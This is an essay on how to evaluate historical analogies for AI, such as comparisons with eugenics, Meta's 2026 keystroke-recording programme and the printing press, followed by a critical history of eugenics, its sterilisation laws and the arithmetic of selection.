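# Comparing AI to eugenics and workplace surveillance: how to judge a historical analogy

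## What people claim when they compare AI to eugenics or workplace surveillance

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) often explain what they find wrong with it by comparing it to something older, commonly eugenics or employers' surveillance of workers. Eugenics, which Francis Galton named in 1883, was the doctrine and movement that sought to improve human populations by controlling who has children. Other critics compare AI to tobacco, petroleum or nuclear weapons. Most of these arguments are historical analogies, in which critics reason that because AI resembles a past case in some respects, it will or may resemble that case in another, usually its harm.

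Three recent examples differ widely. Quinn (2026) reviews *Disabling Intelligences*, a book by Rua Williams, who teaches computing at Purdue University. Williams writes that eugenics separated worthy from unworthy life by race, class, gender, sexuality and disability, and that "the project of AI is producing a separation between worthy and unworthy minds".

In the second example, Meta told its staff in April 2026 that it was installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of the screen (Reuters, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Critics regard the tool as workplace surveillance under another name, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking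 software on employees' computers to capture mouse movements*.

The third comes from academics writing about their own institutions. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI industry's harmful influence on universities mirrors what happened when universities uncritically accepted the tobacco and petroleum industries' reasoning.

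Williams describes a way of valuing people, while Meta's critics classify a piece of software. Guest and colleagues write about how universities behave towards an industry, and their argument does not depend on chatbots having anything in common with cigarettes.

### Four kinds of claim

An identity claim is a claim that an AI system belongs to an existing category, such as workplace surveillance. Strictly speaking, it is not an analogy, because the system is said to be a member of the category and not just similar to it. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, made this kind of claim about Meta's tool, the Model Capability Initiative. She told Reuters that companies had long used logging and screenshot software to look for misconduct, but that keystroke logging went further by subjecting office workers to moment-by-moment monitoring that only delivery drivers and gig workers had previously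 faced.

Meta rejected the label. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees in a meeting on April 30, 2026 that no human was watching their screens and that the company was not using the data for "surveillance or performance tracking", according to a leaked recording that Common Dreams quoted. The two sides largely agree about what the software records, but disagree about whether recording counts as surveillance when the employer promises not to judge anyone by the record. The answer depends partly on how surveillance is defined and partly on who can see the data. A Meta engineer later discovered that staff across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations, and Meta halted the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme remained suspended but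 not cancelled, and that Meta would make participation optional if it resumed.

A claim of descent is a historical claim that AI's methods, ideas or institutions come from the source of the comparison and don't just resemble it. In Quinn's summary, the first chapter of Williams's book makes such a claim about methods, tracing a path from eugenics through statistics to present-day AI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make one about ideals in a paper that traces the goal of building artificial general intelligence to Anglo-American eugenics. The Center for Genetics and Society has reposted the paper's abstract. Meredith Whittaker makes a claim of descent about surveillance in a conversation that the AI Now Institute published as *What is AI?*, where she ties the rise of AI to the privatisation of the internet and the growth of advertising based on tracking people.

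The evidence for descent comes from documents that show who taught whom, which formula or definition passed from one field to another, and who paid for the work. Such evidence can prove the historical link without showing whether the inherited part does any harm now.

A claim of resemblance is that two things share a feature, for instance that both sort people by a doubtful measure. It doesn't require a historical connection between them. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Eugenics and AI*, an entry still in preparation, makes almost entirely this kind of claim. It argues that models trained on data shaped by racism or prejudice against disabled people can create hierarchies that "mirror" the false belief that some groups deserve to rise while others belong at the margins. That argument doesn't depend on whether any eugenicist ever influenced a computer scientist.

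People who use the comparison as a warning claim that experts or institutions were confidently wrong before and may be wrong again. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Olivia Guest, who led the paper on universities, recalled that the tobacco industry used to cite university research it had subsidised as proof that its products were healthy. Eugenics can support the same warning. Standard biology textbooks and respected journals presented it as science, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote approvingly of its aims, as Nautilus recounts in *The Return of a Discredited Pseudoscience* (2026). In her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Abeba Birhane gives AI researchers a similar warning under the heading "Collective Amnesia of the Dark Past". She recalls that genetics, statistics and psychology all once helped refine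 and carry out eugenics, and complains that machine learning revives discredited work on faces with up-to-date models.

A historical comparison can serve as a warning even when the technologies are not closely alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that compare AI with nuclear weapons, found that authors use the comparison partly to draw lessons about what to avoid, which does not require the two domains to be identical. Other comparisons warn that the people raising an alarm can be confidently wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, treats the fear that AI threatens human existence as the latest in a series of panics. It lists earlier alarms that proved false, such as the *New Republic*'s statement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine.

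Writers combine these claims freely. Williams argues for both descent and resemblance in the same book, and an objection to the descent claim does not refute the resemblance claim.

### What "AI" refers to

Each of these claims also needs a specific subject, because "AI" alone is vague. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's survey of 55 analogies for AI, notes that people use the term for widely different artifacts, practices and systems. Williams finds general talk about AI unproductive, so the book divides the systems into six types: automators, simulators, discriminators, predicators, amalgamators and subjugators. Four broader types are enough for comparisons with eugenics and surveillance.

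- Systems that score or classify people. A lender's software for judging mortgage applications is one, and Williams discusses the discrimination that Black applicants have met from such software.
- Chatbots and agents built on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot.
- Algorithmic management: software that assigns, monitors, rates or disciplines workers. It is already routine in warehouses and delivery work in Ireland, where employers use performance data to tighten control over pace and route, according to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*.
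- The project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. The term has no agreed definition. Gebru and Torres contrast AGI with systems that have specific applications: engineers can evaluate those by standard methods, they argue, while nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety.

The four overlap. An employer who asks a language model to rank job applicants is using a chatbot's technology as a scoring system. Meta's programme involved two targets, the recorder on the laptop and the agents that were to learn from it. Some employees feared that the recorder would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, while others feared that the agents would take their jobs. A better filter for passwords would address only the first group's concern.

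Because one word covers all of this, people can take a claim that fits one target and apply it to another that it may not fit. For example, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) uses "digital eugenics" for a variant of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. According to Torres, its adherents want to do away with biology, either by copying human minds into computers or by creating autonomous AIs to replace the human species. The evidence concerns what people want. Torres cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who reports meeting many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and a San Francisco symposium titled "Worthy Successor". Torres then writes, about the option of building separate AIs, that "ChatGPT is a system of this sort", because it is an artificial neural network that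 exists on its own.

Even if everything Torres reports about the successor project is true, calling ChatGPT eugenics requires a further argument. The project was called eugenics because its aim was to replace humanity, but ChatGPT is included because it is a network separate from any human being. A chatbot can be such a network whatever its makers intend.

Baldur Bjarnason draws a broader conclusion in *AI and Esoteric Fascism*, that the AI field "as a whole" has bought into racist ideas about intelligence. The evidence is that Microsoft's paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" and the 2008 doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, both cite a definition of intelligence by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, whose views on race are notorious. Both texts are about general machine intelligence, but much of the field works on other things.

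Defenders of AI can also make the mistake of answering criticism of one kind of system by citing another. For example, the fact that a chatbot doesn't rank people doesn't address a criticism of hiring software.

### The parts of an analogy

The RTÉ article compares Meta's tool to Henry Ford's Highland Park factory, where in 1913 supervisors with stopwatches timed workers to a tenth of a second. Ford's factory is the source case, the past case that one reasons from, and Meta's tool is the target case, the AI system or project that one reasons about. The shared property is the feature of both cases that is supposed to produce the harm, which here is the employer's detailed record of what each worker does.

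A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases. Any two cases a century apart differ in thousands of ways, but a disanalogy matters only if it affects the link between the shared property and the harm. The RTÉ article describes a difference in purpose that might matter. Meta was recording its staff to train agents that could then do office work without them.

Zuckerberg relied on the same difference and drew the opposite conclusion from it. He took it to mean that employees had nothing to fear from surveillance, since the data went into a model and not to a supervisor, whereas the RTÉ article concluded that the watched workers were training their own replacements. Using the data only to train a model could prevent supervisors from punishing workers for what the record shows, but it creates the risk that those workers lose their jobs. Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer at York University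 in Toronto, described a third harm to Reuters, saying that the mere awareness of being monitored shifts power at work towards the employer. On that view, a promise about how the data will be used may change little, because employees still know they are being recorded.

Meta's employees also made a different comparison in May 2026, when flyers in several US offices called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026). The word "extraction" implies that the shared property is taking something valuable from workers, which an assurance that nobody is watching does not address.

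Philosophers of science have related terms for these parts, many of them from Mary Hesse's 1966 work. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) explains that, in her account, the properties two cases share form a positive analogy, while the properties that only one case has, or that take a different form in each, form a negative analogy. Hesse also distinguished horizontal relations, between the two cases, from vertical relations, among the properties of a single case. Ford and Meta both recorded their workers in detail, which is a horizontal relation. If detailed recording did harm at Highland Park, that would be a vertical relation, and someone has to establish it from the factory's history before applying it to Meta. Hesse recognised that people use analogies to persuade as well as to predict. People who liken the state to a father and the citizen to a child are usually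 drawing a moral conclusion, and someone can likewise compare a system to eugenics to condemn it without predicting anything about it.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

Comparisons influence what governments and courts ban, regulate or leave alone. In the mid-2000s, US courts hearing censorship cases about search engines tended to compare them to newspaper editorials, according to LawAI. In more recent copyright suits against the makers of image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Their opponents compared the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which implies that training a model either falls outside copyright law or counts as fair use.

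Identity claims have the most direct legal effect, because they determine which existing rules apply. Ajunwa told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on the surveillance of workers, and that state laws at most require employers to inform workers in broad terms. De Stefano thought European law would probably prohibit a tool like Meta's. The national rules Reuters describes depend on different features of the tool. Italy forbids electronic monitoring that tracks productivity, so Meta's stated purpose might matter there. German courts permit keystroke logging itself only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

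The influence of a comparison has limits. LawAI cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". The "virus" wording moved some of them towards policies modelled on public health, but a majority favoured law-and-order measures under both wordings.

A loose comparison can also lead regulators to address the wrong problem. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) uses the term "gestalt analogy" for a broad comparison that does not specify which property it is based on. In the paper's example, someone who calls generative AI a new printing press may mean the scale on which it spreads material, the damage it does to established authorities or the speed of cultural change, and each reading suggests a different policy. "AI is eugenics" is just as ambiguous. A legislator who takes it to be about ranking people by a bad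 measure might require proof that a test is valid, while one who takes it to be about ranking people at all would want the test banned, however accurate it was.

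## How to test a historical comparison step by step

Good and bad arguments from analogy have the same form, as the philosopher Paul Bartha notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. He writes that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for picking out the good ones, so anyone judging an analogy has to look at what the two cases contain.

### Why counting similarities fails

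Textbooks say that similarities make an analogy stronger and differences make it weaker. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may have inhabitants shows the problem with counting similarities. Reid noted that the planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. Mary Hesse would call these similarities horizontal relations. Reid's list lacks a vertical relation, such as a causal link between having a moon or turning on an axis and Earth's ability to support life.

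A longer list would not supply one. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" works among swans exactly as "is congruent with" works among line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, and so on. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Hesse set three conditions for an analogical argument in science. First, the two cases must share observable properties. Second, those properties must be causally connected to the predicted feature in the source case, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Third, the known differences must not include anything essential to that causal connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable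 when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the "electrical fluid". He knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties with this attraction. But he was proposing an experiment, and a promising guess is enough to justify one. Someone who wants a government to ban a technology because it resembles eugenics needs stronger grounds.

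Bartha's account has two requirements. Under the first, prior association, the person making the argument must state a clear connection, within the source case, between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. Under the second, potential for generalisation, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy. Bartha illustrates both with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To assess this suggestion, one lists the assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and checks whether any lacks a counterpart in three dimensions. In a historical analogy, the explanation of how the harm came about takes the place of the proof.

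In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes how people make comparisons. In Gentner's theory, structure mapping, people match relations rather than objects. A stopwatch looks nothing like logging software, but both can have the same role when an employer records work and then uses the record. When part of the source case has no known counterpart in the target, people infer one. If they learn that the employer with the stopwatch used the record to speed up the work, they will expect the employer with the software to do the same. Matching also makes differences stand out between things that have the same position in both systems. Zuckerberg relied on such a difference, that the record goes to a supervisor in one case and to a model in the other.

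When people draw analogies, they prefer to match whole systems of causally linked relations, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. Bartha warns that a close match doesn't necessarily make a good argument. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so the argument is better for ancient Mars, even though the match is looser.

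### Which differences matter

Bartha's legal examples show that the size of a difference between two cases doesn't determine whether it matters. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness in making the drink would cause harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects.

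The reason for the duty applied to both the lift and the bottle of ginger beer, even though the two objects have almost nothing in common. The crane is much more like the lift, but the reason didn't apply there because of what the workman knew.

The same test works for history. One takes the explanation of how the harm arose in the source case, changes the detail that differs in the target, and asks whether the harm would still have followed. If so, the difference is irrelevant; otherwise it defeats the analogy, at least for that harm. Many differences only make the harm smaller or less likely. Some make the argument stronger, for example that a supervisor with a stopwatch can time only a few workers at once, while software can record all of them. When nobody can say whether the harm would have followed, it is usually because nobody has explained how the harm arose.

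### How people choose their comparisons

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard offered a short routine for officials who have to decide quickly. Donato (2024) summarises it in *A Framework for Foresight*. Officials first write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone proposes an analogy, they list the similarities and differences, and May advised them to keep discussing it until they could name at least three of each. They also ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

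Neustadt and May took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as their model. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the moral similarity helped persuade Kennedy not to order one. They dropped less instructive comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. Donato concedes that it would be simplistic to credit this use of history with defusing the crisis. The rule of three has a further limit, since Achinstein's swans would pass it. Making lists slows people down but doesn't show them which items affect the outcome.

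In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions in 1965 to intervene in Vietnam. Khong found that officials used comparisons with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu to think the problem through, not just to justify choices they had already made. But they used them badly, picking cases for superficial similarities and holding on to them despite contrary evidence.

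Experiments on memory support this. Gentner describes one in which researchers gave people scenarios analogous to scenes in films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when there was little surface resemblance. Experts in a field are better at recalling cases that share only the underlying relations. For everyone else, the first comparison that comes to mind may be appealing because the cases look alike on the surface.

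An analogy can also persuade people without being sound. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* reports experiments in which leaders' appeals to history increased the US public's confidence in their foreign policy decisions. If the effect is similar for technology, a comparison's popularity is poor evidence that it is sound.

### Site, logic and mechanism

Qadri and colleagues, three Google researchers who object to gestalt analogies, propose making comparisons between technologies specific by asking three questions about each technology.

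Their first question is about the epistemic site, the area of human practice where the technology intervenes. The telegraph sped up news reporting, but in the markets it reorganised commodity trading and gave rise to modern financial speculation. Anyone who calls AI the new telegraph therefore has to say whether they mean its effect on news or on markets.

The next step is to compare the governing logic, meaning how each technology organises its material. An index points to where knowledge is, so a reader can go to the source. A language model infers a probable answer from patterns across the text it learned from, without pointing to a source.

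Their last question is about the technical mechanism that carries out the logic. A book index, a library card catalogue and PageRank (Google's method of ranking web pages) use different mechanisms, but all point to sources. With these distinctions, a writer can say that two technologies do the same job with different logics, or follow the same logic through different mechanisms.

The framework also separates structural consequences, which the mechanism itself produces, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. One structural consequence of the printing press was an end to scribes' copying errors, because the press could produce thousands of identical texts. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also depended on movements to translate texts into everyday languages and on the protection of local princes.

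Qadri and colleagues then apply the distinction to language models. They class the loss of provenance, the ability to trace a statement to its source, as structural because a model blends its sources before it answers. Developers can have a model look up documents first, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, but the model still rewrites what it finds. They think retrieval makes the loss partial instead of total, and that citations added afterwards don't repair it. They argue similarly that critics can challenge the author of a signed encyclopedia entry, while a model's summary reflects what is common in its training text and hides how far the sources disagreed.

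The paper acknowledges that the line between structural and contingent consequences is open to dispute. The opacity of AI systems may follow from statistical learning at this scale, or from companies' choices not to publish training data, build auditing tools or invest in research on how models work inside. The paper does not settle which. It first derives opacity from the mechanism and later includes it among defaults that "are still choices". The two statements are compatible if the choice is whether to use the mechanism at all, but then almost any structural consequence is somebody's choice.

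Whether a harm is structural or contingent matters because a structural harm calls for a different design or a ban, while a contingent one calls for conditions on use. A sensible check is to look for a case where the mechanism operates without the harm. One clear case shows that the harm is contingent. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the harm is structural, especially when the technology is new and few institutions have tried to run it differently.

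### Why some historians distrust direct comparison

In the Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023), a historical review, Jonnie Penn explains why comparing AI with a single past technology can mislead. Historians have no robust definition of "technology", and without one, people risk wrongly treating AI and the microscope as equivalents. Penn borrows a working definition from the historian Jon Agar, who describes a technology as a "designed, material means to an end" that intervenes between scales. For example, a bicycle intervenes between scales of distance, and a lamp between scales of brightness.

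Other writers have called machine learning a lens that magnifies knowledge. Penn finds this comparison satisfying at first, but objects that judging what counts as knowledge changes what knowledge is, whereas measuring brightness does not change brightness. The meaning of "AI" has also shifted, from symbolic techniques in the 1950s and 1960s to expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s and neural networks today. Because AI has depended on large-scale digital infrastructure throughout, Penn recommends that policymakers compare it with the history of digital computing rather than with the microscope or the printing press.

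This is more a preference for continuous history than a rejection of comparison. Penn's own review argues that present-day AI descends from colonial administration and Victorian factories. The nearest history is also not always the most useful. A researcher studying how constant measurement affects workers may learn more from a factory than from an early computer laboratory.

Historians also worry about reasoning backward from the present. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Project* at Harvard explains that mainstream historians start from an event and try to explain it, whereas applied historians start from a present choice and search the record for precedents. People who search this way can easily find the precedents they want. The historian Joseph Stieb warns about this distortion, and Donato replies that leaders will use analogies anyway, so they should use them carefully.

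The Belfer Center's *Applied History* adds that the practice restrains snap judgments that a situation is "unprecedented" or "just like" an earlier one. It also gives an example of reasoning from many cases. Graham Allison collected 16 cases in which a rising power faced a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Collecting cases this way makes it harder to rely on one convenient example, though the result still depends on which cases the collector includes.

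### Seven steps

The following procedure combines Bartha's requirements with Neustadt and May's lists and with Qadri and colleagues' concern for remedies.

1. State the claim and its kind: identity, descent, resemblance or warning. The comparison is in trouble if nobody can complete the sentence "AI resembles this case, and therefore…", or if its defenders switch to another kind of claim when someone challenges them.
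2. Name the AI system. A sign of failure is evidence about one system in support of a conclusion about another.
3. Check the historical record. The argument fails if the harm did not occur as described, or if it occurred before the supposed cause was present.
4. Name the shared property and explain how it produced the harm. A property that plenty of harmless things also have, such as being powerful or new, explains nothing until someone adds the missing cause.
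5. Look for differences that break the link. The analogy fails if the harm depended on something that the AI system lacks. An objection fails if it lists differences that would have left the harm unchanged.
6. Try rival comparisons, above all past cases that had the same property and turned out differently. If a rival fits as well and predicts the opposite, the original comparison cannot support a prediction alone.
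7. Match the remedy to the property. The mismatch shows when a proposed rule would leave the harmful property in place, or would restrict systems that don't have it.

Restating an unclear claim can fix it, but the argument fails if its history is false or the link to AI doesn't hold. Someone who claims only that AI descends from an earlier practice can stop at step 3, but concluding that AI is harmful today also requires steps 4 and 5.

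### The printing press as a test case

At a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press, which he said spread knowledge and power widely and led to greater liberty, or more like the atom bomb. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that he did not claim to know the answer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the same hearing that this could be a "printing press moment" but one that required safeguards (CNN, 2023).

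The hopeful version of the comparison is also a claim of resemblance, so the same steps apply even though it predicts a benefit instead of a harm. Hawley was speaking of generative AI and language models, so the claim to test is that chatbots will increase ordinary people's liberty by spreading knowledge to them, as the printing press did. Evidence about hiring software is irrelevant to that claim.

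The historical record supports only part of this. The press made many identical copies of texts available, but its political effects depended on translators, rulers and other people who could have acted differently. So even if chatbots were exactly like the press, they would not guarantee more liberty.

The next step is to explain how printing could have contributed to liberty. It may have done so by making text cheap. Chatbots also produce text cheaply, and the differences between ink and electricity don't affect that similarity. Printing may also have helped by letting readers in different towns read the same page, check it against other books and criticize its author by name. Chatbots don't offer this, because they may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and their answers have no author and often no traceable source. The comparison therefore holds for the cost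 of text but not for shared text that readers can check.

Hawley's rival comparison, the atom bomb, highlights severe and lasting consequences but explains little about what happens when a person asks a chatbot a factual question. The library catalogue and the encyclopedia are better rivals for factual questions because people used them for the same task. Both suggest that users will lose the ability to trace and dispute what they read. Someone worried about military uses of AI would need other rivals. Maas similarly remarks, in a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, that an analogy is more or less suitable to a purpose and never simply "wrong".

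The remedy depends on which property matters. If it is cheap text, a government that wants the benefit should keep access wide. If it is the loss of sources, Qadri and colleagues suggest restricting some models to summarising documents they have retrieved or to searching databases that people can audit. Altman asked for regulation to reduce the risks of "increasingly powerful models". There may be good reasons for that, but the comparison with the press is not one of them, because a weak chatbot can obscure its sources as thoroughly as a powerful one.

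## What eugenics was and why it did harm

The word "eugenics" covers four things that did not always occur together: a theory of heredity, a practice of measuring and ranking people, a social movement, and state coercion. Germany, Sweden and many US states passed sterilisation laws, but Britain, which had the theory, the rankings and the movement, never did.

### Heredity and ranking

In *Eugenics*, a London lecture, Galton (1904) defined the subject as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race". He conceded that "improvement" was hard to define. In the version printed as *Eugenics* (1905), he still hoped the idea would enter the national conscience "like a new religion".

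From 1900, biologists took up Gregor Mendel's neglected experiments on peas, which gave eugenicists a mechanism for inheritance. A recessive trait appears only in someone who inherits two copies of a gene, one from each parent. Someone with one copy is a carrier, who doesn't have the trait but can pass the gene on. Some human conditions do work this way, but *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2010) lists even alcoholism and pauperism among the traits eugenicists attributed to genes. In one of the first genetics textbooks, the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett wrote that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that it improves the person but not the offspring (quoted in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026).

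The most important category was "feeble-mindedness". The review *Feeble-mindedness* (1915) repeats a definition under which a feeble-minded person cannot perform his duties "in the position of life to which he is born", so social position was part of the diagnosis before anyone had studied heredity. It discusses a book by Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a New Jersey institution who had collected the family trees of 327 children there. Another reviewer, Duggan (1915), accepted as fact in *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences* that 2 per cent of schoolchildren were "morons" and that a quarter to a half of prisoners were feeble-minded. Aylward and colleagues report that historians have since found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's research.

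Recent immigrants had scored badly on the US Army's intelligence tests in the First World War, and eugenicists cited the results when they campaigned to restrict immigration. In 1924 Congress set quotas that sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Historians disagree about how much the scores influenced the vote.

### A movement of left and right

By 1914 Britain's Eugenics Education Society had more than 1,000 members, including doctors, politicians, teachers, clergy and many women. Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, welcomed delegates to the first international eugenics congress in 1912. In the United States, *To the Rescue* (1915) announced that the widow of the railway magnate E. H. Harriman would use her fortune to support eugenics, under a board chaired by Alexander Graham Bell.

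Socialists supported eugenics too. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, later a Communist, believed in socially responsible eugenics. He complained that many members of the Society opposed measures to help the children of the poor, and so were trying to fight the effects of inequality by preserving it. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a conservative, wanted family allowances that would encourage the professional classes to have more children.

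Some scientists who disliked where the movement was heading kept quiet. In 1934 Britain's Genetical Society, with Haldane as president, considered a motion to let its committee comment publicly on press claims about heredity. The proposer wanted to answer a Nazi official who had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood". Haldane sympathised but feared a split, and the members rejected the motion by ten votes to five.

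### What states did

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*. Virginia passed its own in 1924, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", and Virginia then sterilised Carrie Buck, the young woman in the case. John Slattery, who directs an ethics centre at Duquesne University, recounts this history in the magazine America. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* reports that US doctors sterilised 18,552 people classed as insane between 1907 and 1940, half of them in California. That figure excludes people classed as feeble-minded, and historians put the American total for the twentieth century above 60,000.

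Germany's law of July 1933 created special courts that could order the sterilisation of anyone with a listed condition, although many of the conditions were not genetic. Historians usually estimate that about 400,000 people were sterilised under the law. In 1920, two German professors, a psychiatrist and a lawyer, had proposed "the destruction of life unworthy of life", and from 1939 the Nazi state murdered disabled patients.

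Democracies also adopted such laws. In Sweden, doctors could sterilise people without their consent from 1935 to 1975. An official inquiry counted about 63,000 sterilisations in those years, some at the patient's own request and others forced or obtained under pressure.

Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 allowed the authorities to confine "feeble-minded" people indefinitely. But in 1931 Parliament voted 167 to 89 against a bill to allow voluntary sterilisation. Aylward and McGuire (2025), in *Defective data*, note that 130 of the opponents were Labour members, and that some critics doubted whether people classed as mentally deficient could give meaningful consent.

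Experts labelled a person and said the condition was inherited. A law then let officials use the label to take away a right, and institutions carried out the decision. The British case helps to show how the harm depended on the law. British eugenicists had the labels and the theory, but Parliament gave officials power only to confine people. The people confined suffered a grave harm, but the law did not allow officials to sterilize them, which is what happened to Carrie Buck in Virginia.

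### The arithmetic of selection

By 1917 geneticists could calculate how slowly sterilisation would work against a rare recessive condition. Suppose the condition affects 1 person in 10,000. If people choose their partners without regard to the gene, the proportion with two copies is the square of the gene's frequency, so the frequency is 0.01. Among 10,000 people, the one affected person has two copies and about 198 healthy carriers have one each. Preventing the affected person from having children therefore removes only 2 of about 200 copies, or about 1 per cent.

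Waxman and Overall (2020), in *Influence of Dominance and Drift on Lethal Mutations in Human Populations*, give the textbook rule for one generation: a frequency of *X* becomes *X*/(1 + *X*). Put another way, 1/*X* goes up by exactly 1 each time. After *n* generations, a starting frequency *q*₀ has become

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* *q*₀).

When *q*₀ is 0.01, its reciprocal is 100. Halving the frequency means raising the reciprocal to 200, which takes 100 generations, or at least 2,500 years. The condition would then affect 1 person in 40,000. Halving the number of affected people takes about 41 generations. Haldane (1924) gave an equivalent formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* and credited the solution to Punnett and the mathematician G. H. Hardy. He added that it was no wonder recessive oddities still turned up in most domestic breeds of animals.

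The formula assumes perfect enforcement and no new mutations, so a real programme against such a condition would be slower. But selection works much faster when the condition is common.

| People affected at the start | Fall in cases after one generation | Generations needed to halve the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17.4% | about 4 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 10% | about 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 41 |

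Eugenicists and their critics drew opposite conclusions from the same assumptions. Punnett calculated in 1917 that reducing feeble-mindedness from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Opponents of sterilisation cited this calculation in their pamphlets. In 1924 Fisher replied that, on Punnett's own assumptions and a starting rate of 1 in 100, feeble-mindedness would fall by 17.4 per cent in a single generation. He added that the decline would be faster because feeble-minded people tended to marry each other.

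The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Then the psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, who had worked with people diagnosed as feeble-minded, objected that only about one in twenty of them had parents with the same diagnosis, so sterilising every such parent could prevent at most 5 per cent of cases. By the end of 1930 the Society had dropped Fisher's figure from its main pamphlet. Fisher's arithmetic was correct, but he had wrongly assumed that feeble-mindedness was a single recessive trait.

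### Bad science and wrong aims

One objection to eugenics is that its science was bad, and much of it was. In *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* (1913), David Heron of London's Galton Laboratory attacked American researchers for analysing some families only if at least one child was "defective", which guaranteed an excess of defective children in their data. In a survey of patients at an institution in Colchester, published in 1938, the physician Lionel Penrose found that mental disability had many causes, both genetic and environmental. He later used Fisher's statistical methods to argue that a slight improvement in the environment could easily outweigh any effect of selection.

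But correcting the science did not necessarily make eugenicists give up. Heron thought that bad methods were holding eugenics back. Punnett, who had shown how slowly sterilisation would work, concluded that eugenicists should find the carriers and restrict their reproduction as well. For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, that would mean restricting 198 healthy carriers for every affected person. The American biologist H. S. Jennings helped explain the arithmetic to the public but still wrote that "every case saved is a gain".

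The political scientist Diane Paul explains in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (2001) that many advocates of sterilisation did not much care whether feeble-mindedness was hereditary. They thought institutions were expensive and that the people in them made bad parents. Sterilising patients and sending them home saved money, which became more attractive during the Depression. Refuting the genetics would not have answered that argument.

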